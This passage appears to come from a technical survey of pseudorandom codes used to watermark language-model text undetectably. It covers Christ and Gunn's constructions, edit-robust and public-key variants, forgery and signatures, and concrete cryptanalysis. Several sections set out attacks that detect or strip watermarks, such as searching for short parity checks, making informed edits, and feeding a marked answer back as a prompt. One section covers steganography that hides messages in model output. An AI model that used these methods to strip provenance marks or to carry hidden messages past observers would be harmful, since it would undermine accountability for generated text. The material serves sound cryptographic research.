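Long checks are hard to find but sensitive to noise. The number of even checks varies by chance by about √r/2, and noise reduces the signal to rc^t/2. The signal is detectable only if c^t is larger than about 1/√r. The number of independent checks can't exceed the number of symbols n, so at a fixed noise level, t can grow at most in proportion to log n.

An adversary can easily find short checks by trying every possible set of positions. A codeword of 16,384 symbols has about 700 billion sets of three positions. The adversary can ask the model repeatedly for a long series of coin flips, for which the text follows the codeword closely, and look for sets of three positions whose parity is the same across answers unusually often. If the encoder's own noise flips 10% of the symbols, about 400 answers are enough to identify the true checks. An ordinary computer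 can easily search all 700 billion sets, so three-symbol checks are too short to be secure. The same method defeats checks of any fixed length t in polynomial time.

This leaves checks that each involve about log n symbols, times a constant small enough for the checks to work despite the expected noise. If n = 16,384 and each check involves t = log₂ n = 14 symbols, there are about 10^48 possible checks, far too many to try.

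The adversary might still detect the planted checks in G by a cleverer method. Christ and Gunn give two arguments against this, each based on a different assumption.

One argument relies on making G so narrow that the planted checks leave no trace. A given check holds for all g columns of a completely random table with probability 2^(−g). With g = 100 and t = 14, about 10^18 of the possible checks would hold by chance, which hides the planted ones. Christ and Gunn prove that, for suitable sizes, even an adversary with unlimited computing time can't distinguish such a G from a random table. But the secret s then has only on the order of log² n bits, so the codewords look random only if learning parity with noise is hard for unusually short secrets. With a g-bit secret, the problem must resist attacks that run in time 2^(O(√g)). *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*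 (2026) also names this kind of subexponential hardness as the basis of pseudorandom codes.

The other argument allows a much wider G and, for learning parity with noise, needs only the ordinary assumption that no polynomial-time attack exists. However, a wide random table would have few or no accidental checks, so the planted ones leave a trace. Christ and Gunn therefore need a second assumption, which they call the planted XOR assumption, that no efficient program can find this trace. They show that if no efficient program can detect one planted check, none can detect many planted in a slightly narrower table. A reviewer found that the assumption was false for the table sizes in the first version of their paper, and they changed the sizes.

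### From codeword to watermark

The codeword replaces the random seed. For each answer, the program generates a new codeword x and uses its bits in the seed-bit sampling rule. The text is then a noisy copy of x, and the detector runs the decoder on the text. It needs no access to the prompt, the model or a record of past answers.

The watermark is undetectable because its codewords are pseudorandom. If an efficient program could distinguish the watermarked model from the original, someone could use it to test whether a source of strings produces all codewords or all random strings. They would seed the model with the strings and run the program on the outputs. Random strings would give outputs from exactly the original model's distribution, while codewords would give watermarked outputs. The program's guess would therefore reveal which kind of string was used, which pseudorandomness rules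 out.

Three sources of noise separate the text from the noiseless codeword: the encoder flips some bits on purpose, the sampling rule produces mismatches where the model is fairly certain, and the editor changes symbols. If the errors are independent, their correlations multiply:

c = (1 − 2η) × c_sampling × (1 − 2q),

where q is the share of symbols that the editor flips. For a symbol to which the model gives a probability of 0.1, the sampling rule matches the seed 60% of the time, so c_sampling is 0.2. If the editor then flips a quarter of the symbols, the combined correlation is 0.1, ignoring the encoder's noise, and the text matches the seed 55% of the time. As long as each source flips fewer than half the symbols, some correlation remains.

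Replacing a token with a random one of the same code length changes about half of its binary symbols, so replacing half of the words flips about a quarter of the symbols.

Christ and Gunn prove that, if at least one of their two assumptions holds, then for any constant p below 1/2 there is a zero-bit pseudorandom code that survives any pattern of flips affecting at most a fraction p of the symbols. The flips may depend on the codeword but not on the key. Christ and Gunn use this code to build a watermark that is undetectable and sound. The detector recognises the watermark in any text with sufficiently high entropy, even after each binary symbol has been flipped independently with probability p. Detection also works on an excerpt with enough entropy, because the program fills a long answer with many short codewords and the excerpt only has to contain one of them.

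The code has to tolerate more kinds of error than the watermark theorem covers, because sampling noise is concentrated at positions where the model is nearly certain of the next word. The detector has no way to locate those positions.

"Constant" means that the share of errors stays the same as the text gets longer. The designer must choose p in advance and set the length of the codewords and checks to match. The theorem guarantees that long enough codewords work but doesn't give the required length. It also assumes that every surviving symbol stays in its place. Deleting a single word would shift all the later symbols out of line with the checks.

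### The price in text

Suppose that the encoder's noise and the sampling noise together leave a correlation of 0.2 per symbol. A check of three symbols then has a correlation of 0.2³ = 0.008, so it is even 50.4% of the time instead of 50%. With about 16,000 checks, the expected surplus of even checks equals one standard deviation of the chance variation, so the detector would still often be wrong. If edits halve the correlation per symbol, the correlation per check falls to 0.001, and the detector needs a million checks to reach the same point.

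Reliable detection, with a false-alarm rate of one in a million and a miss rate of 5%, requires about 41 times as many checks, or 640,000 for unedited text and 41 million for edited text.

| Symbols per check | Correlation per check, unedited | Checks needed, unedited | Checks needed if edits halve the correlation per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 26,000 | 410,000 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 640,000 | 41 million |
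| 4 | 0.0016 | 16 million | 4.1 billion |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 400 million | 410 billion |

A detector that had the seed would need only about 1,000 symbols at the same correlation, as in the earlier example of counting matches. Without the seed, the detector needs more symbols because every answer uses a fresh codeword. It cannot compare the text with the codeword that was used, and can only test relations among several noisy symbols.

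A text must have at least as many binary symbols as the detector has independent checks. At 17 symbols per token, 640,000 symbols are about 38,000 tokens, roughly a third of a novel. This assumes a correlation of 0.2 on every binary symbol, which corresponds to about eight bits of entropy per token, much more than Yang, Li and Holtzman measured in tuned models. The operator could instead assign a single random bit to each token, which concentrates the entropy on fewer symbols, but the same number of symbols would then require 640,000 tokens.

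These figures are for three-symbol checks, which are insecure. Each additional symbol multiplies the required number of checks by 25, or by 100 if edits have halved the correlation. The encoder's noise, which pseudorandomness requires, increases the number further. If the sampling noise alone leaves a correlation of 0.2, an encoder that flips 10% of the bits reduces it to 0.16, and detection then requires almost four times as many three-symbol checks.

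The proof is even more demanding, because Christ and Gunn set the detector's threshold well away from one half to make false alarms negligible as the text grows. Their bound covers three-symbol checks at a correlation of 0.2 only if r is at least 5^15, or about 30 billion. An operator would use a lower threshold, but the factor of 25 is the same at any threshold.

Low-entropy text is therefore a much bigger problem for this construction than for a watermark whose detector has the seed. If the correlation per symbol halves, detection by counting matches needs four times as much text, while detection by counting three-symbol checks needs 64 times as much.

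### Codes with a secret order of symbols

Christ and Gunn also suggest a simpler code, but they have no proof of its secrecy. The operator takes any good error-correcting code, adds some noise to each codeword, and rearranges the symbols of every codeword in the same secret order. The key-holder restores the original order and runs the usual decoder. The rearranged code corrects as many substitutions as the original and carries almost as many message bits.

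Whether the result looks random depends on the code. Reordering doesn't lengthen the parity checks, so the search described above can still find them if they are very short. Christ and Gunn note that the method fails for a classic family of such codes that Robert Gallager introduced in 1962. They name polar codes as a candidate but don't know whether reordered polar codes look random.

*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) turns this idea into a construction based on the permuted codes conjecture. The construction uses larger alphabets than 0 and 1, and the key also relabels the individual symbols. The conjecture covers codes in which the number of symbols in every parity check grows as a power of n. The paper derives it from an earlier conjecture about "permuted puzzles" and argues that the resulting watermark may resist even attacks that run in subexponential time.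 But it describes both conjectures as relatively new, and its tests led to a negative result for a variant without the relabelling.

*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) reports that constructions since the original approach rest on a wider range of assumptions and give stronger guarantees against substitutions, but that progress on insertions and deletions has been slower.

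### Carrying a message

The zero-bit code can carry a longer message if the operator uses one block of text per bit. Christ and Gunn represent a 1 by a codeword and a 0 by a random string of the same length. The detector tests each block and reads a 1 wherever it finds a codeword. They add an extra codeword at the end to show that a message is present, since a message of all zeros would otherwise contain only random strings.

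The key also includes a secret rearrangement of the symbols across all the blocks. This spreads an editor's damage almost evenly over the blocks, so each block can tolerate its share. Otherwise, an editor could destroy the first bit by scrambling the first block, which may be only a small part of the text.

This method requires very long texts. With blocks of 640,000 symbols, a 64-bit identifier takes 65 blocks, or about 42 million symbols. By comparison, the capacity calculation for the seed-bit rule at the same correlation gave a minimum of about 2,200 symbols.

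Ordinary codes with sparse checks carry messages at a high rate because their decoders use the failed checks to work out which symbols are wrong. But when each check covers t symbols, the usual decoder tolerates an error rate of at most about (log t)/t, which shrinks towards zero as the checks get longer. Since secrecy requires checks that grow with n, Christ and Gunn use the checks only to recognise codewords.

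They get a higher rate by sending only a short random string r through the slow code. A pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random string into a long random-looking one, turns r into a mask. The sender encodes the actual message m with an ordinary error-correcting code and adds the mask. Before the secret rearrangement of the symbols, the codeword is

slow code(r), followed by ordinary code(m) ⊕ mask(r).

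The first part looks random because the slow code is pseudorandom, and the second because the mask hides all the structure of the ordinary code. The receiver recovers r, recomputes the mask, removes it, and corrects the remaining errors. Removing the mask doesn't spread errors to other symbols.

The first part has the same length for every message, so the rate approaches that of the ordinary code as messages get longer. Christ and Gunn therefore obtain a constant-rate pseudorandom code for any constant share of substitutions below one half. In a constant-rate code, the number of message bits grows in proportion to the number of symbols.

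At the lengths of real documents, the fixed part accounts for most of the symbols needed. If r has 128 bits and each block has 640,000 symbols, the fixed part takes up more than 80 million symbols. A 64-bit identifier is shorter than r, so this construction would need more symbols than encoding the identifier the way r is encoded. Even for a message of a million bits, the second part could be as short as 34 million symbols at the capacity of this channel, less than half the length of the first. The constant rate applies to very long messages and doesn't make user identifiers practical in single answers.

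### Robust steganography

Constant-rate codes also solve an old problem in steganography. In a standard scheme, the sender encrypts the message and hides each encrypted bit by sending an innocent document whose hash value matches that bit, much as in the scheme of Hopper and colleagues. If the warden alters a single document, one encrypted bit may be wrong, and the receiver can lose the whole message.

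Adding an ordinary error-correcting code to the encrypted bits would create a pattern the warden could find. Earlier robust schemes avoided this by having the two parties share a state, such as a counter, that gave them a fresh mask for every message. If a message was lost and the counters no longer matched, the receiver couldn't read later messages.

Christ and Gunn replace the encryption with a pseudorandom code. The receiver then needs only the key, and can read each message regardless of what happened to earlier ones. They describe this as the first steganography scheme without shared state that has both provable secrecy and any tolerance for errors. In a public-key version of their codes, anyone may have the table G and the pad but only the receiver has the checks, so a stranger can send a hidden message that only the receiver can find.

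The secrecy proof for the simplest version requires a hash function that gives 0 and 1 equally often on unwatermarked documents. If no such function is available, one that meets a weaker randomness condition is enough, but the watermark is then less robust.

For language models, the sender uses the constant-rate codeword in the sampling rule instead of the zero-bit codeword. The receiver can recover the message from any text with high enough entropy, even after random substitutions at any constant rate below one half. The receiver doesn't need the prompt, unlike in Yan and Murawaki's method, so the scheme also works as an undetectable multi-bit watermark.

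## Constructions for insertions, deletions, informed editors and forgery

Deleting one symbol moves every later symbol up by one place. Suppose a sparse parity check consists of positions 3, 17 and 42, and an editor deletes symbol 10. Positions 17 and 42 now hold the original symbols 18 and 43, so the check comes out even only about half the time. A substitution damages only the checks that contain the changed symbol, but an early deletion damages nearly all checks.

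The detector could test each stretch of text at several alignments, but deletions can leave the intact stretches too short for the codes described so far, which need tens of thousands of symbols. If an editor deletes one word in 20 at random, fewer than 1% of starting points begin an unbroken run of even 100 words.

Codes for insertions and deletions often use a fixed synchronization string. The encoder attaches a marker from the string to each symbol, and the decoder uses the markers to recover the symbols' positions. Golowich and Moitra (2025), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, point out that every codeword would contain the same markers, so it is unclear how to make such a code look random. Fresh random markers for each answer would hide the pattern, but the detector would need them, and *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* notes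 that sending them would itself require a pseudorandom code that survives edits.

### The majority code for random deletions

Christ and Gunn replace each bit of a pseudorandom codeword with a long block of random bits whose majority equals that bit. If the codeword bits were truly random, the blocks would be too, so the longer string is still pseudorandom. The new decoder cuts the received text into as many equal blocks as the codeword had bits, takes the majority of each, and runs the decoder for substitutions on the resulting bits.

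This works because random deletions fall fairly evenly across the text. Suppose the codeword has 1,000 bits, each block has 1,001 symbols, and an editor deletes a tenth of the symbols at random. The decoder's blocks are about 900 symbols long. Even in the middle of the text, where the drift is greatest, a block boundary is typically about 150 symbols from its proper place. For most blocks, the majority is still correct 80 to 90% of the time.

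Sampling from a language model adds more noise. If each symbol matches its seed bit 60% of the time, the majorities are right only about 55% of the time. At that rate, even the insecure three-symbol checks described earlier need a codeword of about 41 million bits. The blocks must also grow in proportion to the codeword to keep the drift small, so the text would need more than a quadrillion symbols.

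In theory, the code tolerates random deletions and random substitutions together, at any constant rates below 100% and 50% respectively. To turn it into a watermark, Christ and Gunn assume that the text is "variable", meaning roughly that it repeats few words. Golowich and Moitra object that the proof in effect treats mismatches between the model's text and the codeword as independent, although earlier words strongly influence later ones.

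Ordinary edits are less evenly spread. If someone cuts a tenth of the first half of the text and leaves the second half unchanged, the midpoint ends up about 25,000 symbols, or 26 blocks, from where the decoder looks for it.

### Indexing codes for worst-case edits

Golowich and Moitra make the order of the symbols irrelevant. They start with a binary pseudorandom code that survives substitutions and list the positions of the ones in its codeword. For example, the codeword 01101001 has ones at positions 2, 3, 5 and 8, so the encoder could output the symbols 5, 2, 8, 3, 5, 2. The decoder writes a 1 at every position that appears in the list and a 0 everywhere else.

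Moving a symbol does not change the recovered codeword. Deleting the 8 flips one bit, and deleting the first 5 flips none because another 5 remains. Replacing a symbol flips at most two bits. The decoder therefore has to handle only bit flips, whatever insertions, deletions and substitutions an editor makes.

The list must look random. For a codeword of n bits, the encoder draws about 0.69n random numbers between 1 and n, so each position appears with probability one half. It then renames the numbers to make the set of positions match the codeword as closely as possible. A small mismatch usually remains because the two sets differ slightly in size.

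A language model often can't emit the symbol the code requires, so most symbols in the text may be wrong before anyone edits it. Golowich and Moitra therefore assign several symbols to each position and keep the assignment secret. A wrong symbol is then about as likely to stand for a position in the list as for one outside it, and the correct symbols still leave a detectable signal. The code tolerates edits to any constant share of the symbols below 100%.

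To mark text, a secret hash function assigns a code symbol to every token in the vocabulary. The program favours tokens assigned to the next symbol of the codeword, as far as the model's probabilities allow. The guarantee depends on a parameter α:

- the passage needs more than a fraction 6α of the highest entropy that its vocabulary allows;
- the vocabulary needs at least (8s/α)^(2/α) tokens, where s is the number of code symbols;
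- the share of edits it tolerates is on the order of α².

With α = 1/8 and s = 1,000, which is far too small for a secure code, the text needs more than 75% of the maximum entropy and the vocabulary needs about 10^77 tokens. Golowich and Moitra suggest treating groups of tokens as single large tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and α = 1/100, groups of about 237 tokens would be large enough, and the entropy requirement would fall to about one bit per ordinary token. But the watermark could then survive edits to only about one group in 10,000, ignoring constants, and changing one word alters a whole group. The operator would also need the probabilities of all possible groups.

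The scheme is undetectable if some keyed functions look random on random inputs even though each output depends on only about log n input bits. Golowich and Moitra consider this assumption weaker than those of Christ and Gunn. Their substitution code fills a codeword with random strings, each followed by one output bit of such a function, then masks and shuffles the codeword. Because each output bit depends on so few bits of its string, enough of the relations between strings and output bits survive the errors for the key-holder to detect them.

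### Editors who have seen other answers

Christ and Gunn's guarantees, like Golowich and Moitra's, cover an editor whose changes don't depend on other watermarked answers. Cohen and colleagues point out that even ordinary users send several prompts and combine the results.

Some watermarks that survive heavy editing fail completely against users who have seen marked answers. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that leaves its answer unmarked whenever the prompt contains its watermark. A user can request a marked answer, send it back as a prompt, and receive unmarked text without editing anything. The older definition of robustness doesn't cover this attack, because someone who has never seen a marked answer can't carry it out.

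A code is adaptively robust if no efficient editor who requests codewords can find a change, within a stated limit, that makes decoding fail. Alrabiah and colleagues prove that, with suitable parameters, Christ and Gunn's yes-or-no code is adaptively robust to any constant rate of substitutions below one half, even if the editor has the public encoding key. This settles a conjecture by Cohen and colleagues. No code can tolerate changes to half the symbols, because an editor could then make the codeword completely random.

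If the code carries a one-bit message, the limit is one quarter of the symbols. Two codewords of 1,000 symbols, one for each message, differ in about 500 places. An editor who has both can change about 250 symbols of one to produce a string equally close to each.

An editor who can query the detector is more dangerous still, since they can change a few words at a time and keep the changes that bring the text closer to passing as unmarked. To cover this case, Alrabiah and colleagues compare the real code with an imaginary ideal system. The ideal encoder returns a fresh random string for each message and records it. The ideal decoder returns the message if the text is close enough to a recorded string, and otherwise reports that it found none. A code is ideal if no efficient program that queries both the encoder and decoder can distinguish it from this system. Detector queries then reveal nothing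 that the editor couldn't learn by comparing the text with the strings the encoder has already given them.

Alrabiah and colleagues show how to turn any adaptively robust code for one-bit messages into an ideal code with a constant rate. The only addition is a pseudorandom function, and the ideal code tolerates the same share of substitutions as the original code.

A public encoding key makes the problem harder, because an editor can also create codewords using randomness they choose. The corresponding standard is chosen-ciphertext security, a term from encryption for security against someone who can submit strings to the decoder and see the results. Alrabiah and colleagues achieved it in the random oracle model, which treats a hash function as returning a truly random value for each new input. Döttling, Joux and colleagues (2026), in *Chosen Ciphertext Secure Pseudorandom Codes in the Standard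 Model*, achieved it without this idealisation. Their codes have a constant rate, tolerate a constant share of adversarial substitutions, and can be based on many standard cryptographic assumptions.

### Permuted codes and editors who hold the key

The codes of Christ and Gunn and of Golowich and Moitra hide patterns of only about log n symbols, so an adversary can find the patterns in about n^(log n) steps. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* avoids this attack by combining the noise and secret reordering described earlier with relabelling the alphabet separately at each position.

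The construction's secrecy depends on the permuted codes conjecture, which fails for some codes if the noise, the reordering or the relabelling is missing. Without the reordering, for example, an adversary can add two codewords of a binary code to cancel the relabelling, then run the ordinary decoder. The main statistical evidence for the conjecture is a proof that, for alphabets of constant size, a number of codewords proportional to log n look random even to an adversary with unlimited computing time. The proof may therefore cover only a handful of codewords, though chatbot users can collect millions.

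The construction uses Reed–Solomon codes to survive edits. Each codeword lists the values of a low-degree polynomial at many points. Different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a point, so a decoder can identify the right one from a fairly small share of correct values. The encoder picks positions at random and writes each position number in binary, followed by the scrambled value at that position. With 1,023 positions and 1,024 possible values, each pair takes 20 bits.

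The decoder slides a window along the text and lists every pair of position and value that could have produced the window's contents after a few edits. Each position ends up with many wrong values, but these are unlikely to fit a common polynomial. If the polynomial has four coefficients and each position has a list of 50 candidate values, the decoder can find the polynomial as long as at least 453 of the 1,023 lists contain the right value.

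Decoding depends only on the number of edits, so it works even if the editor knows the key. An operator could therefore publish the detection key without reducing the number of edits needed to remove the watermark. But publishing it might still help forgers.

Language model text needs a modified version of the code, because sampling can make almost half the binary symbols wrong and leave too many candidates. The modified code stores several values after each position number, and its secrecy depends on a slight variant of the conjecture. For text with α bits of entropy per token, the resulting watermark tolerates a share of edits on the order of α^7, ignoring logarithmic factors. It was the first undetectable watermark to tolerate a constant share of worst-case edits at a constant entropy per token, but that share can be tiny. Without the other factors, it would be 0.8% for α = 1/2 and one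 in ten million for α = 0.1.

### Higher message rates

*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* describes a binary code for edits that uses the assumptions of Christ and Gunn and allows a public encoding key. The code relies on a randomised procedure to turn edits into substitutions. The procedure reads a string from left to right. At each step it copies the current bit to the output, then moves to the next bit with probability one half and otherwise stays to copy the same bit again. An edit puts the readings of the original and edited strings out of step, but they tend to line up again. With constant probability, k edits cause at most about k² differences in the output.

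The encoder starts from a codeword that survives substitutions and runs this procedure backwards, flipping bits where the codeword contradicts the pattern of repeats. The detector runs the procedure forwards on the text and checks for the original codeword. Since the procedure works only some of the time, the encoder produces many independent blocks, and the detector needs to recognise only one.

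The damage grows with the square of the number of edits, so the number of edits the code tolerates grows more slowly than the text. For example, the guarantee might cover 1,000 edits in a million symbols but only 10,000 in a hundred million, so the tolerated share falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. Sampling alone usually causes more mismatches than this, so the code doesn't directly provide a watermark for ordinary text.

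The paper uses the code to build others that carry messages at rates close to one half over the binary alphabet and close to one over larger constant alphabets. If the alphabet can grow with the security parameter, codes with a rate of 1 − ε can tolerate insertions and deletions at a rate of nearly ε, which is the best possible trade-off.

For errors chosen by an efficient adversary, Lu, Silbak and Wichs (2026), in *Achieving Shannon Capacity for Computationally Bounded Errors*, reach the rate that Shannon's theorem allows for random substitutions. If a share p of the binary symbols is wrong, that rate is

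1 − H₂(p), where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With 10% errors, the rate is about 0.53 message bits per symbol. The codes are pseudorandom. The secret-key version remains secure against an adversary who can query the encoder and decoder, while the public-key version's security against decoder queries relies on the random oracle model.

Unique decoding is possible only if the error rate p is below one quarter. The seed-bit rule already produces mismatches in 40% of positions when the model gives a symbol a probability of 0.1. At that error rate, the public-key code of Lu and colleagues can still return a short list of possible messages, at a rate of 0.029 bits per symbol. This rate equals the capacity calculated earlier for the same rule with a decoder that doesn't know the model's probabilities.

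| Construction | Changes it tolerates | Message rate | Encoding key | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn, majority code | Constant share of random substitutions and deletions | Yes or no only | Secret or public | Learning parity with noise, either in a subexponential form or with planted XOR |
| Golowich and Moitra | Constant share of any edits, with a large alphabet | Yes or no only | Secret, or public if the substitution code is | Keyed functions of a few bits look random |
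| Alrabiah and colleagues | Constant share of substitutions, by an editor who can query the detector | Constant | Secret, or public with a random oracle | Subexponential learning parity with noise |
| Döttling and colleagues | Constant share of substitutions, by an editor who can query the detector | Constant | Public | Any of several standard assumptions |
| *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* | Constant share of any edits, even by an editor with the key | Yes or no only, as built | Secret | Permuted codes conjecture |
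| *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, binary version | Any edits, but a share that shrinks with length | Close to 1/2 | Secret or public | Same as Christ and Gunn |
| Lu and colleagues | Share p of errors, by an efficient adversary | 1 − H₂(p) | Secret or public | Pseudorandom codes, plus a standard subexponential assumption for public keys |

### How robustness helps forgers

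A watermark that survives small edits remains detectable even when those edits reverse the meaning of the text. Suppose a model generates the statement that two drugs are safe to take together, and someone inserts the word "not" before "safe". Nearly all of the signal remains, so the detector links the operator to a statement that its model did not generate. If a watermark tolerates changes to 10% of a 300-word answer, a forger can change 30 words without removing it.

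Soundness does not protect against forgery, because it covers only text written independently of the key. Digital signatures offer a stricter guarantee. The signer uses a secret key to compute a short string from a document, and anyone with the public key can check that the string matches the document. Changing even one character of the document invalidates the signature. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) note in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* that a watermark can't meet this standard and also be robust, since any edited text that still passed would count as a forgery.

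*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) hides an ordinary digital signature in the text. The program writes an opening passage normally, signs a hash of it, adds error correction, and masks the result to look random. It then encodes each bit of the masked signature in the following text by redrawing a short block of tokens until the block's hash equals that bit, which takes two attempts on average.

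Anyone with the public key can detect the watermark, but no one else can. So a patient could check a medical summary without showing it to the operator, and a court wouldn't have to rely on an operator that was under suspicion.

The detector accepts text only if it contains a long run of tokens copied exactly from a marked answer, and the guarantee against removal also requires such a run. A 512-bit signature at ten tokens per bit takes 5,120 tokens, not counting the opening passage and error correction, so changing one word every 5,000 tokens would void the guarantee. A forger can also add false sentences before or after a copied passage.

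Christ and Gunn keep a secret detector that can recognise the model's text after someone has edited it, and add a separate public algorithm that identifies which part of a text the model wrote. Nobody can efficiently produce text that the public algorithm wrongly attributes to the model, but the algorithm relies on ordinary signatures, so it isn't robust to edits. The signature scheme in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) has the same weakness, because it tolerates no change to the signed block. The paper conjectures that signatures able to withstand small changes are possible.

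Lin and colleagues constructed such signatures. They compute a property-preserving hash of a block of text, a short digest for checking whether another block differs from the original in at most a set share of symbols. They then sign the digest with an ordinary signature and hide the result in the next block. The verifier extracts the signature from each block and uses it to check the previous block. Text passes only if its blocks, apart from the last, are close to consecutive blocks of a genuine answer.

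This limits how far a forger can depart from a genuine answer, but the forger could still stay within the limit by inserting a "not" and replacing another word to keep the length the same. The scheme therefore also lets the verifier recover the original wording from the digest and the edited text, and so see that the model's version had no "not".

The scheme handles only substitutions. Its blocks must stay aligned, so inserting or deleting a single symbol near the beginning can defeat it. The version with a secret verification key tolerates a constant fraction of substitutions in each block, but the public version tolerates only a fraction that shrinks as the blocks get longer.

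The digest also takes up a lot of space. Recovering the original from a block of n symbols, a share δ of which have been substituted, requires a digest of about nH₂(δ) bits, because there are about 2^(nH₂(δ)) possible patterns of changes. If the next block can carry only 0.029 bits per symbol, as in the seed-bit example, δ can be at most about 0.3%. The ordinary signature and any errors in the next block lower this limit further.

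A multi-user watermark can help find the person responsible for a forgery. Trying a separate key for each of 180 million users would be slow, but the scheme of Cohen and colleagues uses two keys for each bit of the user number, so a 28-bit number needs only 56 keys. To handle users who combine their answers, the scheme uses a fingerprinting code, a set of user numbers designed so that a mixture of them still identifies at least one of the people involved and nobody else.

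Tracing a user takes much more surviving text than detecting the watermark. If the underlying scheme can detect the watermark from one block, reading an L-bit message takes on the order of Lλ blocks, where λ is the security parameter. For a 28-bit message and λ = 40, that is about 1,100 blocks, ignoring constants. With c colluding users out of n, the number of blocks needed grows as c² log²(c) log(n) λ, so going from two colluders to ten multiplies it by about 280. Each block tolerates the same edits as before, but an editor can prevent tracing by deleting most of the blocks, even if the watermark is still detectable in the rest.

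Tracing works best when the forger obtained the text through their own account. If someone copies an answer that another user has published and reverses its meaning, the watermark points to that user rather than the forger.

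## Tests of the hardness assumptions at the length of real answers

An asymptotic security proof applies to every code that is long enough, but it doesn't give the minimum length. A 300-word answer has about 400 tokens, or 6,000 to 7,000 binary symbols. Cryptanalysts judge a scheme at a fixed length by how many operations the best attack they can find requires. Designers commonly want this to be at least 2^128, more than any computer can perform.

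### Why sparse parity checks allow a search

An adversary can search for the hidden checks in Christ and Gunn's code in n^O(log n) steps, because each check involves only about log n of the codeword's n symbols. This quasipolynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential.

*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* extends the attack to a wider class of binary codes. Suppose each codeword contains a random string r and a bit f(r) that tends to stay the same when r has random errors. The function f can be written as a weighted sum of parities. If errors flip a tenth of the bits, a parity of 10 bits keeps 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its correlation, while a parity of 100 bits keeps about two parts in ten billion. To survive the errors, f must therefore depend on parities of only O(log n) bits, and an adversary can search for those. The permuted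 Reed–Solomon code is outside this class because its decoder uses many symbols together and no single bit survives noise.

A quasipolynomial attack can still be too slow to be practical. One that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs 2^128 steps when n is only about 2,500 symbols. But the exponent in a real code is smaller than log₂ n, because each symbol added to a check weakens the signal, and sampled text is very noisy.

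### The planted XOR correction

One of the two secrecy proofs by Christ and Gunn uses the planted XOR assumption, that no efficient program can tell whether a random table contains a hidden parity check. In the first version of their paper, they set the table's width to a fixed share of n to simplify the notation. An anonymous CRYPTO 2024 reviewer pointed out that the assumption was false at that width. The theorem that refuted it was in an updated version of a paper Christ and Gunn had already cited.

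In the repaired proof, the width grows as a smaller power of n, such as n^0.9, which avoids the attack and preserves the results. The other proof relies only on learning parity with noise, so the error didn't affect it.

The repaired condition gives little guidance at the length of real answers. It permits a table of width n^0.9 and excludes one of width n/10, but for a million symbols n^0.9 is about 250,000 and n/10 is 100,000. The permitted table is narrower only when n exceeds ten billion.

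### How many usable bits a token has

Liu and Sakzad (2026), in *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking*, measured how much of a codeword real text can carry. They ran GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia text, splitting each GPT-2 token into 16 binary choices and each Llama token into 15. In 36% of GPT-2's choices and 65% of Llama's, the likelier value had a probability of at least 0.99, so those choices carry almost no signal under the seed-bit rule.

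An operator can embed codeword bits only in choices where the less likely value has some minimum probability. This leaves fewer bits, but a larger share of them match the codeword.

| Minimum probability of the less likely value | Llama-2-7B, bits per token | Llama-2-7B, mismatches | GPT-2, bits per token | GPT-2, mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 44.5% | 16 | 39.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.66 | 23.6% | 5.42 | 22.3% |
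| 0.2 | 1.64 | 16.1% | 3.51 | 15.1% |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 10.3% | 2.30 | 9.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 5.1% | 1.20 | 4.9% |

At a minimum of 0.2, a 300-word Llama answer can hold about 650 codeword bits, and about a sixth of them will be wrong before anyone edits the text. Text the models wrote themselves had somewhat more room, at 2.17 bits per token for Llama and 4.01 for GPT-2. Both models are old, and the tuned models that Yang, Li and Holtzman measured are more predictable than base models, so a current chatbot may well have less room.

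Skipping also complicates detection, because reading the codeword requires knowing which choices the operator skipped. That depends on the model's probabilities, which depend on the prompt, and a detector usually doesn't have the prompt.

### The sparse-parity code at real lengths

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, measured how much computation an adversary with the public encoding key needs to detect the watermark, or to remove it with no more editing than it would survive if the edits were random. They considered codewords of up to 2^17 symbols, which is enough for 4,096 tokens at 32 symbols per token, a generous allowance.

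Detection can take as few as 2^22 operations (about four million), which is trivial for an ordinary computer. The paper's formulas give roughly this figure for checks of three symbols. Longer checks make detection harder, but it still takes fewer than 2^128 operations for checks of up to 14 symbols, the longest the decoder can use if 7.4% of the symbols are wrong. The paper takes that error rate from a related watermark for images. The derivation of this limit also corrects a slip in Christ and Gunn's formula, which would have allowed checks of 19 symbols.

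Some of the weakness comes from the key generator, which sometimes produces keys that force two positions of every codeword to be equal, apart from noise. At 2^17 symbols, nearly every key does this if the checks have three or four symbols. Wang and colleagues give a revised generator that makes such keys negligibly rare but takes on the order of n³ steps instead of n². This flaw therefore doesn't count against the hardness assumptions.

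The removal attack exploits the difference between random and informed edits. Suppose 10% of the symbols are already wrong and an editor flips 20% at random. Some flips correct existing errors, so the error rate rises only to 26%. An editor who knew which symbols were wrong could avoid them and reach 30%. Finding the wrong symbols takes about 2^73 operations for 2^17 symbols, whatever the length of the checks. A designer could plan for 30% errors instead of 26%, but would then have to use shorter checks, which are easier to detect.

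For removal to take 2^128 operations, the code needs more than 2^24 symbols, or about 17 million. The longest model output that Wang and colleagues considered, 32,768 tokens, holds a sixteenth of that number. These figures assume the adversary has the encoding key. An operator could keep the key secret, but very short checks would still be insecure.

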